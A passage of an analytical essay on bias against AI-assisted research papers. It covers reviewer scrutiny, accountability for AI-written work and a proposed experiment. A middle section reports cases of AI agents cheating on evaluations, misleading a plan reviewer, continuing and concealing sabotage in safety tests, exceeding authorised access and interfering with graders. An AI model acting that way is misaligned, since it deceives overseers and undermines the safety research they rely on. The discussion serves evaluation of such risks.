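These effects may be smaller in ordinary peer review. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a later field experiment in which reviewers preferred statistically significant results, but not by a huge amount. An AI label could also affect reviewers differently from an unwelcome result, because it describes how the authors did the research and doesn't contradict the reviewer's beliefs about the subject.

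### AI-assisted text in conference reviews

A pattern in real peer review looks like reviewers searching harder for flaws. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from the machine learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. To detect AI text, they compared the words in each paper with the word frequencies typical of human writing and of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They estimated which mixture of human and AI writing best fitted the paper, and called it AI-assisted if the AI share was above 15%. This method detects AI wording but can't show who had the ideas or ran the experiments.

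At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviewers who showed no sign of using AI themselves gave AI-assisted papers an average rating of 4.15 and other papers 5.12. To compare papers of similar quality, Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as the measure of quality and examined the remaining ratings. AI-assisted papers scored about 1 point lower than others when the set-aside rating was 3 or less, but there was almost no difference when it was 8 or more.

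The conferences used double-blind review and the reviewers saw no AI label, so they could react to AI only if they recognised it in the writing. In the experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, readers of abstracts did no better than chance at recognising it. If the reviewers didn't notice the AI text, neither suspicion nor dislike can explain the lower scores.

If reviewers did notice the AI phrasing, harder searching fits the pattern well. A reviewer who recognises it may start checking everything, and she will find many more flaws in a weak paper than in a strong one.

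Real differences in quality could also explain much of the pattern. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest group and 2.2% of the highest. If they are worse on average, an AI-assisted paper rated 3 is probably worse than another paper rated 3, because one noisy rating can't capture the whole difference. The WSDM analysis had the same problem. If this explanation is right, strong AI-assisted papers should also receive some penalty. But the highest group contained only 29 AI-assisted papers, so Sharma and colleagues could easily have missed a penalty of half a point.

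Dislike of the writing style fits the scores less well. It should lower the marks for presentation most, but across all papers, AI-assisted ones averaged 0.31 points lower for presentation, 0.31 for contribution and 0.36 for soundness. Irritation with the prose might still lower the other marks too, and reviewers might forgive the style of a paper they admire.

Comparing reviews of the same paper gives little support to either suspicion or dislike as an explanation. Reviewers who used AI to help write their reviews tended to be more lenient than those who didn't. If only the reviewers who worked without AI were harder on AI-assisted text, the gap between the two groups should be clearly wider for AI-assisted papers. It was 0.34 points for those papers and 0.24 for the others, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.058). Reviewers who used AI may have been suspicious too, which would hide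 the effect. Differences in quality seem to me the most likely main cause, but nobody recorded how long these reviewers read or whether the flaws they reported were real.

### When a harder search is fair

It can be reasonable to search harder for mistakes where one expects to find them. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, defends this with the example of Cebes, a character in one of Plato's dialogues. In Kelly's version, Cebes doesn't believe in immortal souls, and Socrates offers him an argument for them. If Cebes rejects the argument only because he disagrees with its conclusion, he is being dogmatic. But his disbelief might lead him to study the argument until he finds a word that changes meaning halfway through. That mistake is a good reason to reject the argument, and just as good whether Cebes or a believer in immortal souls finds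 it.

Kelly also points out that scientists spend more effort on results their theories can't explain than on results they can. Few people would call that irrational. Similarly, a reviewer who finds that a program was trained on its own test data should mark the paper down, even if she opened the code only because of the AI label.

She goes wrong when she compares that paper with others she read less carefully. Suppose she reviews many papers with 8 flaws each, spending six hours on each AI paper and three on each human one. She will find an average of 3.6 flaws in the AI papers and 2.1 in the human ones. She may conclude that AI papers have about 70% more flaws, which seems to confirm her suspicion, but the difference comes from the extra time she spent because of that suspicion.

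Kelly accepts this objection. Someone who knows that she examines unwelcome evidence more closely should be less confident in the beliefs this habit has favoured. Kelly compares her to a person who hears about a man called Leopold from a single informant, then learns that the informant has passed on only the bad news. That person should now think better of Leopold.

In the model, the reviewer can correct for her effort by dividing the number of flaws she found by the share she expected to find:

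estimated flaws = flaws found ÷ (1 − exp(−0.1*t*))

Three hours give 2.1 ÷ 0.26 and six hours give 3.6 ÷ 0.45, both about 8. If she prefers to deduct points per flaw, and half a point per flaw is right after three hours, she should deduct only 0.29 per flaw after six. Real reviewers don't know their detection rates this precisely, but a rough correction is better than none.

The correction doesn't work if the reviewer was bound to find the flaws she was looking for. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), a reply to Kelly, argues that close scrutiny is rational only if the person could still come to judge the evidence generously. A reviewer who reads until she has found three flaws, and then rejects the paper, doesn't meet this condition. She will find three flaws in almost any paper, so the number is uninformative. The time she takes is more informative, averaging 4.3 hours for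 a paper with 8 flaws and 2 hours for one with 16.

Where a reviewer looks also matters. MIT philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that people with opposing views move further apart partly because they look for flaws in different places (*How do reasonable people disagree?*, MIT). A reviewer might spend three hours on every paper but check the references and code only when an AI wrote it, and correcting for time alone would miss that difference.

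### What a paper earns by surviving

Finding no serious flaw in a paper is stronger evidence that it is sound after a long search than after a short one. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that 70% of human papers and 40% of AI papers are sound, and that each unsound paper has one serious flaw. Serious flaws are easier to find than minor ones, so suppose the chance of missing one after *t* hours is exp(−0.5*t*), which is 22% after three hours and 5% after six.

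If a three-hour search finds no serious flaw, Bayes' rule gives a human paper a 0.91 chance of being sound and an AI paper a 0.75 chance. If a six-hour search finds none, the AI paper's chance is 0.93. A reviewer who doubles her effort because of the label and finds no serious flaw should therefore be slightly more confident in the AI paper than a colleague who found none in a human paper after the usual three hours.

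The result is different for unsound papers, because the longer search exposes more of them. The next table compares three reviewers who know that an AI did the work with a blind reviewer who assumes a human author, reads for three hours and gives a paper a zero chance of being sound if she finds the serious flaw. The gap is the difference between their average estimates that a paper is sound, in percentage points:

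| Reviewer who sees the AI label | Gap for unsound papers | Gap for sound papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reads for 3 hours | 4 | 16 |
| Reads for 6 hours and gives credit for the harder search | 16 | −2 |
| Reads for 6 hours but judges a clean paper as if she had read for 3 | 17 | 16 |

Rational scrutiny therefore widens the gap for unsound papers and narrows or reverses it for sound ones. If flaws are hard to find, the gap for sound papers narrows but does not reverse. At the minor-flaw rate of 0.1 per hour, it falls from 29 points to 21. A reviewer who simply dislikes AI would take a similar amount off both kinds of paper, unless she had already given the unsound ones the lowest possible score.

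Sharma and colleagues found a large gap for weak papers and almost none for strong ones, which resembles the second row. But they sorted papers by a reviewer's opinion, and testing this prediction requires sorting them by verified correctness.

The prediction also applies only to estimates of whether a paper is sound. Sound papers have minor flaws too, so an overall score that drops by half a point for each one will be lower after a longer search. Extra hours spent without finding a flaw are evidence of soundness only if they could have exposed it. A reviewer with only a PDF might read for six hours and still have almost no chance of noticing that the authors picked the best of many runs.

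### What to record

Edwards and Smith timed their readers but gave them no known errors to find, while Mahoney's manuscript contained a known error but there was no record of how long each reviewer spent reading. An experiment that separates prejudice from evidence needs to measure both, along with two other things:

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Time spent on each paper | Whether the label lengthened or shortened the search |
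| Files opened, such as code, data and appendices | Where the reviewer looked, and whether she could have found the flaw there |
| Real flaws found | Whether the extra effort produced anything |
| False alarms | Whether she became readier to call something a flaw |

To separate real flaws from false alarms, researchers need papers with flaws they have planted or confirmed independently. Suppose blind reviewers report two real flaws and one false alarm in three hours. If reviewers who see the AI label take six hours and report nearly twice as many of each, they have searched harder. If they instead report two real flaws and four false alarms in three hours, they have lowered their standard for what counts as a flaw. If the time, real flaws and false alarms all stay the same but the rating still falls, harder searching can't be the reason.

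## Safety research by AI systems that might sabotage it

A longer search is less likely to expose errors that an AI system planted on purpose than errors it made by accident. Fear of such sabotage is greatest in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. An AI system that does this research influences how people train and restrict later systems, perhaps including its own successors, so a reader might distrust its findings more than ordinary error rates would justify.

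### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe agents running Claude Opus 4.8 that did such research at Anthropic. The agents looked for ways to correct ten faults in smaller language models:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- deception
- hallucination
- concealing uncertainty
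- jailbreaks, in which a model complies with a disguised harmful request
- prompt injection, in which it obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing
- power seeking
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- privacy violations
- social bias

Five agents worked on one fault at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on three to five public benchmarks:

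share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, closes 75% of the gap. The program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

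Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was 20% ahead of the best human one, which implies that the best human method closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

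The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were helped by luck. Anthropic therefore treats the result "less as a direct comparison" than as support for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

### What an outsider could check

The study's claims differ in how far a reader has to trust Anthropic or the agents:

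| Claim | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| A method improves a small model's scores | The published code and benchmarks, a freely available model and a GPU |
| Agents outperform experienced researchers | A new trial in which people can also test and revise their ideas |
| The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts | The full records of what the agents did |
| Claude Sonnet 5 nearly matched Anthropic's own alignment training of Opus 4.8 | An unreleased early version of Opus 4.8 |
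| The improved models would behave better in real use | Evidence from real use, after any further training |

Rerunning the code can confirm a score, but not that the score measures the right thing. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the study on Anthropic's blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner write that an objective benchmark determines whether a fix works, "not a fallible human". But fallible humans chose the benchmarks, which the other version more cautiously calls "pre-specified". Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a method could harm abilities they didn't measure.

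Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed suspicious records and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. This isn't evidence of sabotage, which is an attempt to make people believe something false rather than to get a high score. It does show that the agents sometimes concealed what they were doing. The model that looked for cheating was also the same one that did the research.

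### How sabotage differs from accident

A check that covers most of a project will find most accidental errors, but a saboteur can guess what reviewers will check and leave that part correct. A check that catches 98% of accidental errors may therefore catch a smaller share of deliberate ones.

A good record is also less reassuring about sabotage than about carelessness. An agent that makes careless errors in a tenth of its tasks has only a 0.5% chance of completing 50 tasks without one, so 50 clean results nearly rule out that much carelessness. But if all 50 tasks were unimportant, an agent that saves its sabotage for important work would produce the same results, so the record is almost no evidence of whether it would sabotage an important task.

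Copies of one model may also share an aim. When several people work on a project, a dishonest researcher risks being exposed by the others. But five copies of a dishonest model might all protect the same false result, and a sixth might approve it in review.

An example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose that 40% of an AI system's findings are sound, 59% are wrong by accident and 1% are sabotaged. A check passes 95% of the sound findings, 2% of the accidentally wrong ones and 90% of the sabotaged ones. These inputs are invented, including the 1%. Out of 10,000 findings:

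| | Before the check | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| Wrong by accident | 5,900 | 118 |
| Sabotaged | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,008 |

A finding that passes has a 0.95 chance of being sound (3,800 ÷ 4,008). Of the 208 wrong findings that pass, 90 are sabotaged, so sabotage accounts for over two fifths of the remaining doubt, though its initial probability was 1%. If all the wrong findings were accidental, the chance of a passing finding being sound would be 0.97. The possibility of sabotage therefore lowers confidence in the finding by 2 percentage points, or less than a tenth of a rating point at the earlier rate of one point per 25 percentage points.

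More checking of the same kind doesn't help much. A second, independent check with the same pass rates would reduce accidental errors from 118 to about 2, but 81 sabotaged findings would still pass and account for nearly all the remaining doubt.

A poor check gives a very different result. In the earlier examples, ordinary review passed 80% of sound papers and 40% of accidentally wrong ones. If it also passes 90% of sabotaged ones, a finding that passes has only a 0.57 chance of being sound, and sabotage accounts for less than 4% of the chance that it is unsound. A reader therefore has good reason to doubt the finding even if she is certain that the AI meant well.

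*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even without sabotage, because many alignment tasks are too vague to supervise well. The research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving people wrongly confident that a model was safe. Copies of one model may share blind spots as well as aims, so even their accidental errors may not be independent.

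### Whether AI systems sabotage research

To test directly for sabotage, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, placed four Claude models in 297 simulated scenarios as research agents inside an AI company (*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*). *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that such scenarios can vary whether the research concerns safety and whether it would change the model being tested or a different one, which helps show whether a model acts to protect itself.

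AISI found no unprompted sabotage. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. When asked, the models could also reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use, so they may have behaved better because they recognised a test.

In another test, AISI gave the models a record of work in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning didn't match what it told users in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI notes that models may never face this situation in practice, although one could inherit unfinished work from another. The test suggests that some models can hide sabotage, but it is weak evidence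 that they would start it.

Anthropic also assesses its own models, and its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The report concedes that these abilities might be stronger, and that the models might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". The November assessment of Mythos 5.2 did too, and the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. These ratings cover every kind of catastrophic harm from misalignment, so they can't replace the invented 1% in the example.

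AI agents have taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, though none of the incidents described here involved research sabotage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test it ran in July, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, when later asked about one of these people, gave invalid reasons for believing that the person was invented for the exercise. The investigators interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which the model favoured conclusions that would let it complete the task acceptably.

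Motivated reasoning falls somewhere between accident and sabotage. An agent that wants to finish a project might persuade itself that a doubtful result is good enough, without any wish to undermine safety research. Its errors would tend to make the project look more successful than it was, and other copies of the model might make the same errors.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company told investors in its October stock-market filing about incidents in which AI models tried to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them. The company added that its monitoring doesn't cover every use and might miss subtle misbehaviour. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely sabotage is.

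As of late November 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI system deliberately sabotaging a research finding outside a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour, such as working around access restrictions, and none involves a falsified finding. This is only mildly reassuring, because competent sabotage might have gone unnoticed, even though clumsy sabotage would probably have been found. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after the cybersecurity incidents, but it was looking for signs of internet access and could easily have missed an altered experiment.

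Some users accuse Claude of sabotage. El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos* quotes Pietro Schirano, the founder of a start-up, who says Claude models try to sabotage AI research at every stage. Anthropic denies training Claude to do this and blames much of the behaviour on excessive caution. The suspicion has some basis, because *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the company removed undisclosed research safeguards from an earlier model, Fable 5, in June. But such restrictions are different from a model choosing to sabotage work. Some of the accusations also rely on Claude's own accounts of its behaviour, and the software entrepreneur Drew Breunig points out that a model will usually apologise when a disappointed user confronts it, whatever it did.

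### When suspicion is reasonable

A small probability of sabotage matters more when many decisions depend on the findings. In the example, about 2.2% of the findings that pass are sabotaged. Suppose a company bases its safety plan on 20 of them. If each finding is sabotaged independently of the others, there is about a 36% chance that at least one is sabotaged, but almost no chance that most are. If copies of one model produced all 20 and sabotage either all or none, there is a 2.2% chance that the whole plan rests on false findings.

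A saboteur can also choose which findings to falsify. If acting on a sabotaged finding does ten times as much harm as acting on an accidental error, the 90 sabotaged findings account for 88% of the expected harm from the 208 wrong ones. That may justify expensive extra checks before a company uses a finding to train its next model, even though the possibility of sabotage barely changes the rating of a single paper.

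The opposite danger is suspicion that no evidence can reduce. A critic can answer every successful check by saying that a competent saboteur would have passed it. In the example, passing does raise the probability of sabotage, from 1% to 2.2%, but it also raises the probability that the finding is sound from 40% to 95%, so a critic who rejected every finding that passed would usually be wrong. Failing the check lowers the probability of sabotage to about 0.2%, so a critic who becomes more suspicious after either result isn't using the check as evidence.

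Suspicion of sabotage is also a convenient reason to reject unwelcome results. Someone who doubts that AI can help with alignment might suspect sabotage when agents report an easy way to prevent deception, yet accept an AI finding that alignment is harder than expected. A saboteur could have reason to falsify either result. Human researchers sometimes falsify results too, so the risk counts against AI research only to the extent that it exceeds the risk with humans.

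### Evidence that should reduce the suspicion

The most direct evidence would come from people who reproduce a finding from its description, using their own code and tests that the original agents never saw. If they use AI, they should use a model from a different developer, since another copy of the original model might share the aim of sabotage. Agreement between models trained in similar ways would be weaker evidence.

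Researchers can also measure how well an audit catches sabotage by planting errors and counting how many it finds. If the audit in the example passed 20% of sabotaged findings instead of 90%, sabotage would account for only about a seventh of the remaining doubt. The planted errors would have to be as well hidden as errors a capable AI system would plant, or the test would overstate how much sabotage the audit catches.

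Tests of a model's motives would be more convincing if the model couldn't distinguish them from real work, but AISI has not yet achieved this. Outside reviewers can help by examining evidence that a developer doesn't publish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though further analysis would have improved parts of the report.

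If evidence of this kind lowered the estimated share of sabotaged findings from 1% to 0.1%, sabotage would account for about 7% of the doubt about a finding that had passed the original check, and accidental errors would again be the main reason for doubt.

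## Who answers for a paper written by an AI

Honest mistakes and sabotage both make an AI system's findings less likely to be true. Readers would still want an accountable author even if AI systems were as reliable as people, because nobody can question, blame or punish an AI. Two penalties from 2026 show whom research communities currently hold responsible for an AI's mistakes.

### Bans and withdrawn acceptances

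In May 2026, arXiv threatened to ban authors for a year if they submitted AI output without checking it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty on X. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that it was not announced on a formal page of arXiv's site. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that authors failed to check the output, such as an invented reference or a leftover chatbot note telling them to fill in the real numbers from their experiments. Dietterich's reason, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), is that after such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper".

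A moderator has to flag the paper and a section chair has to confirm the evidence, according to ETV Bharat (2026), and the authors can appeal. Dietterich said that after the ban, a peer-reviewed venue would have to accept an author's papers before arXiv would take them. But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) in July that arXiv would impose this condition only in some cases and would typically lift it after three such papers.

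The penalty usually falls on every co-author. Sigurðsson makes exceptions for people listed as co-authors without their consent, and for teams of thousands, which arXiv would trust to find and discipline the person responsible. CERN Courier does not report how many authors arXiv has suspended.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected over 100 papers it had accepted after peer review for its 2026 conference, because they cited works that don't exist (ACL, 2026). While checking the final versions, the organisers used software to flag doubtful references, and experts confirmed which ones didn't exist. According to its proceedings, ACL accepted 2,296 papers for the main conference and 2,163 for a companion volume, so the rejections affected a little over 2% of accepted papers. All the co-authors lost the publication, whoever had compiled the bibliography, though they can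 resubmit through the normal process.

arXiv and ACL both punish people for failing to check what they put their names to, not for using AI. arXiv allows authors to use it if they disclose it, and ACL's rule also covers references that a person invented.

### Why journals don't accept AI authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the research, draft or critically revise the manuscript, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. An AI agent that plans experiments and writes them up might meet the first two. The ICMJE excludes AI systems because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

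The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, gave a similar reason in a 2023 position statement. It added that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for ACL's conferences, also excludes AI authors and makes all human authors fully responsible for their methods, results and writing.

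A paper that follows these rules has a person who answers for it, however much of the work an AI did, so the rules are not a reason to rate AI-assisted work lower. The objection applies mainly to papers that no human signs, or that humans sign without being able to vouch for them.

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI to be the first author and to contribute substantially to the planning, experiments and writing. Humans could be co-authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 315 submissions. The organisers rejected 62 as incomplete and had three language models review the other 253. Human experts then assessed the 79 with the best scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

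The organisers asked the humans for openness about the work more than for a guarantee of it. Each submission needed one checklist on methods and ethics and another on the AI's role. For each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper, the authors chose one of four levels, from "at least 95% human" to "at least 95% AI". The conference website, Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* (2025), was set up to show these answers beside the reviews and, where available, an automated audit of the code. Bianchi and colleagues mention no requirement that a human take responsibility for the results, but they think human co-authors need to check the references carefully.

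Their software flagged at least one reference as invented in about 56% of the 253 complete submissions to Agents4Science, compared with 2% of papers at ACL. The lack of an accountable author is not necessarily the reason for the gap. ACL counted only accepted papers and only references that experts had confirmed as false, while Agents4Science counted every complete submission and relied on a web search that may have missed real works. AI systems had also done more of the research and writing for the Agents4Science papers.

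### People check more when they have something to lose

One argument for accountability is statistical. Authors who risk their reputation have a reason to check their work, so a paper with an accountable author is more likely to be right. If fear of a penalty were the only motive, an author would check her references when:

time needed to check < chance of an invented reference × chance of being caught × cost of the penalty

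Suppose checking references takes 4 hours, an unchecked list has a 10% chance of containing an invented reference, and the author would give up 400 hours of work to avoid a ban. If arXiv catches and punishes every case, her expected loss from skipping the check is 40 hours, so she checks. If it punishes one case in twenty, the expected loss is 2 hours, so she skips it. These figures are hypothetical, but Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, described the same problem to Times Higher Education. He expects thousands of offending manuscripts a year, and arXiv's staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they punish only a few, authors have little reason to change.

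A harsher penalty could make up for rare enforcement, but it would be hard on the few who are caught. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, already considers the ban too harsh. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, he agrees that people should think less of authors with AI-generated references, but compares the offence to speeding, which he says shouldn't carry the death penalty.

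The threat of a ban also works best against faults that are easy to prove. An invented reference is undeniable once someone has looked for it, but a reader may never learn that the authors ran an experiment thirty times and reported only the best run. Having an accountable author is therefore better evidence that the references are real than that the paper has no hidden errors. Conscientious authors will check for hidden errors even without the threat of an arXiv ban, because they care about being right.

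If accountable authors do produce sounder papers, a reviewer can rate an AI-written paper lower partly because it has no accountable author. That reduction should be smaller the more strictly the paper has been checked.

### Needing someone to vouch for a claim

The other argument is that relying on a claim may require a person to vouch for it, even if its source is reliable. People often cite two philosophers on this point, though one supports it less than he may seem to.

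John Hardwig argued in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that scientists can't avoid taking one another's word. In an earlier article he had described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. A reader who accepts such a result doesn't have the evidence herself, only reason to believe that other people do, so she relies on their honesty, competence, care and awareness of their own limits. Hardwig didn't think peer review and replication removed this dependence, because reviewers take much of what they read on trust and scientists seldom repeat each other's experiments.

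Hardwig makes a strong case that readers have to rely on something they can't check, but that doesn't have to be a person. Scientists also rely on telescopes and statistical software, not because these have good character but because people have tested them. Honesty and care matter in his account because they make the evidence more likely to be good. Readers could get the same reassurance from an AI system's long record of sound results, so much of his argument is compatible with the statistical argument.

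His account is more useful for seeing what goes wrong when an AI does one part of a project. Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes another of Miller's objections to the arXiv rule, in which he asks what an author should do about a citation on technical material that only a co-author understands. A human co-author can vouch for the citation, but if an AI wrote that part and none of the authors understands it, they have all taken responsibility for something none of them can defend.

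Richard Moran's argument in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) depends more directly on there being a person. He distinguishes telling someone something from giving them evidence of it. A friend who walks in with a wet umbrella gives you evidence of rain without vouching for anything. If she tells you that it's raining, she takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and you can hold her to it if it's false. On Moran's "assurance view", that responsibility is part of your reason to believe her. A paper that an AI wrote and no human signed would then resemble the umbrella, in that it might be excellent evidence but nobody would have vouched for it.

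Jennifer Lackey objects in *Learning from Words* (2008) that a stranger who overhears the friend has just as good a reason to expect rain, although the friend has assured him of nothing. This matters less for research, since a published paper is addressed to anyone who reads it. Lackey's other objection is harder to answer. If the friend is bad at judging the weather, her willingness to take responsibility doesn't make rain any more likely, and if she is good at it, her reliability seems to be the reason to believe her.

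A defender of Moran can reply that only the person a speaker addressed has a right to complain if the speaker was wrong. That may be true, but it concerns what people owe each other and gives no reason to think a claim is less likely to be true because nobody has vouched for it.

### A correct proof that nobody signed

Suppose an AI proves a theorem, Lean accepts the proof, and specialists agree that the formal statement means what it should. No person signs the paper. A reviewer accepts that the theorem is true but lowers her score because it has no accountable author. Whether this is prejudice depends on what she was asked to score:

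| Question | What a missing author could still affect |
|---|---|
| Is the theorem true? | Nothing, because the check has settled it |
| Should a journal publish the paper? | Who corrects the text, declares conflicts of interest and answers disputes over credit |
| Should a funder pay for further work? | Who does the work and accounts for the money |
| Should a company rely on the theorem in a product? | Who explains which conditions the product has to meet |

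If the review form asks only whether the theorem is true, marking it down is a mistake and counts as prejudice in the sense used here. But the referee may have a good reason to refuse if the form asks whether to publish. She could give the theorem full marks for correctness and still recommend that the journal wait until somebody agrees to answer for the paper.

When two experimental findings are equally likely to be true, an accountable author can still be a reason to choose one over the other. Suppose a hospital could adopt either of two findings, each with a 3% chance of being wrong. If the first is wrong, its author would take 2 months to discover the error and warn the hospital. Nobody is responsible for the second, and the hospital would take 12 months to notice an error in it. The expected time spent acting on a false finding is 0.06 months for the first and 0.36 months for the second,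 so the hospital has good reason to prefer the first, although it should be equally confident in both.

How reviewers treat comparable human work can help distinguish those who care about accountability from those who dislike AI. Like an AI, a mathematician who died last year can't answer questions or be punished, yet few readers would take points off her last theorem. A reviewer might object that the mathematician vouched for the theorem when she submitted it, which an AI can't do. That reviewer should then restore the points once a competent person has checked the AI's paper and vouched for it. If the reviewer still marks the paper down, at least part of the reason was something other than the lack of an accountable author.

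### What a signature adds

The obvious remedy is for a person or organisation to take responsibility for the AI's work. OpenAI partly did this when it withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts and revised 14 others. When someone signs a paper, readers have somebody to contact and arXiv has somebody to ban, even if the signer has checked nothing.

An author's promise to take responsibility for a paper is weak evidence that the paper is right. If every author has to make the promise, careless authors will make it as readily as careful ones, so it doesn't show that an author took care. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis argues that long bibliographies have lost their value in a similar way. They used to show that an author had put effort into studying the literature, but AI can now produce them with almost no effort. A promise to take responsibility has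 always been easy to write, and it puts the author at risk only if she may later be penalised for a mistake.

A signature can do harm if readers mistake it for a check. In the earlier examples, 40% of AI papers were sound. Suppose half of the people who sign such papers check them and hold back 80% of the unsound ones, while the other half sign without looking. About 77% of the papers the first group signs will be sound, but only 53% of all signed papers will be. A reader who assumes that every signer has checked will be 24 percentage points too confident on average.

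Limiting how many papers a person can sign for gives her a reason to choose carefully. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which applies from October, a submission is guaranteed a review only if a qualified person agrees to serve as a reviewer or chair and vouches that the paper is ready for a leading conference. Each person can vouch for at most two submissions. The policy responds to a shortage of reviewers. Of roughly 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% came from authors with no available publication record.

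arXiv introduced its own limit in October, after monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 two years later. Gault (2026) reports that each researcher can now submit two papers a month. The aim was to protect volunteer moderators, but the limit also means that an author who submits an unchecked AI paper gives up one of her two places. Neither limit shows that anyone has checked the results, and vouching that a paper is ready for a conference is not the same as vouching that it's true.

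A signer could help readers more by stating exactly what she checked. Nobody can honestly vouch for each of the 17 million lines in Alpöge's proof, but a person can vouch that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that independent checkers accepted the proof. For an experiment, she could state that she reran the code and read the logs of every run, including the discarded ones. Others can test this by asking her for the output and the logs. If she never ran the code, she lied about a specific fact, which is easier to prove than carelessness.

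## An experiment that separates prejudice from evidence

A reader who trusts a signed statement of what somebody checked doesn't have to guess whether the work is correct. To find out why reviewers rate AI-labelled papers lower, researchers could therefore give some reviewers convincing evidence that a paper is correct and see whether the label still lowers the rating. They could take much of the design from two existing studies. One compares criminal defendants who pose the same risk, and the other counts how many planted errors people find in an AI-written paper.

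### Defendants with the same true risk

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) studied 595,186 cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant can go free until the trial. Judges are supposed to release most people and hold those likely to commit misconduct, such as missing a court date. The judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants.

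The two groups might have differed in risk, so this figure alone doesn't show discrimination. Researchers often deal with this by comparing defendants with similar criminal records. Arnold and colleagues instead compared defendants with the same "misconduct potential", meaning what they would actually do if released:

unequal treatment = (1 − *m*) × gap among defendants who would behave + *m* × gap among defendants who would not

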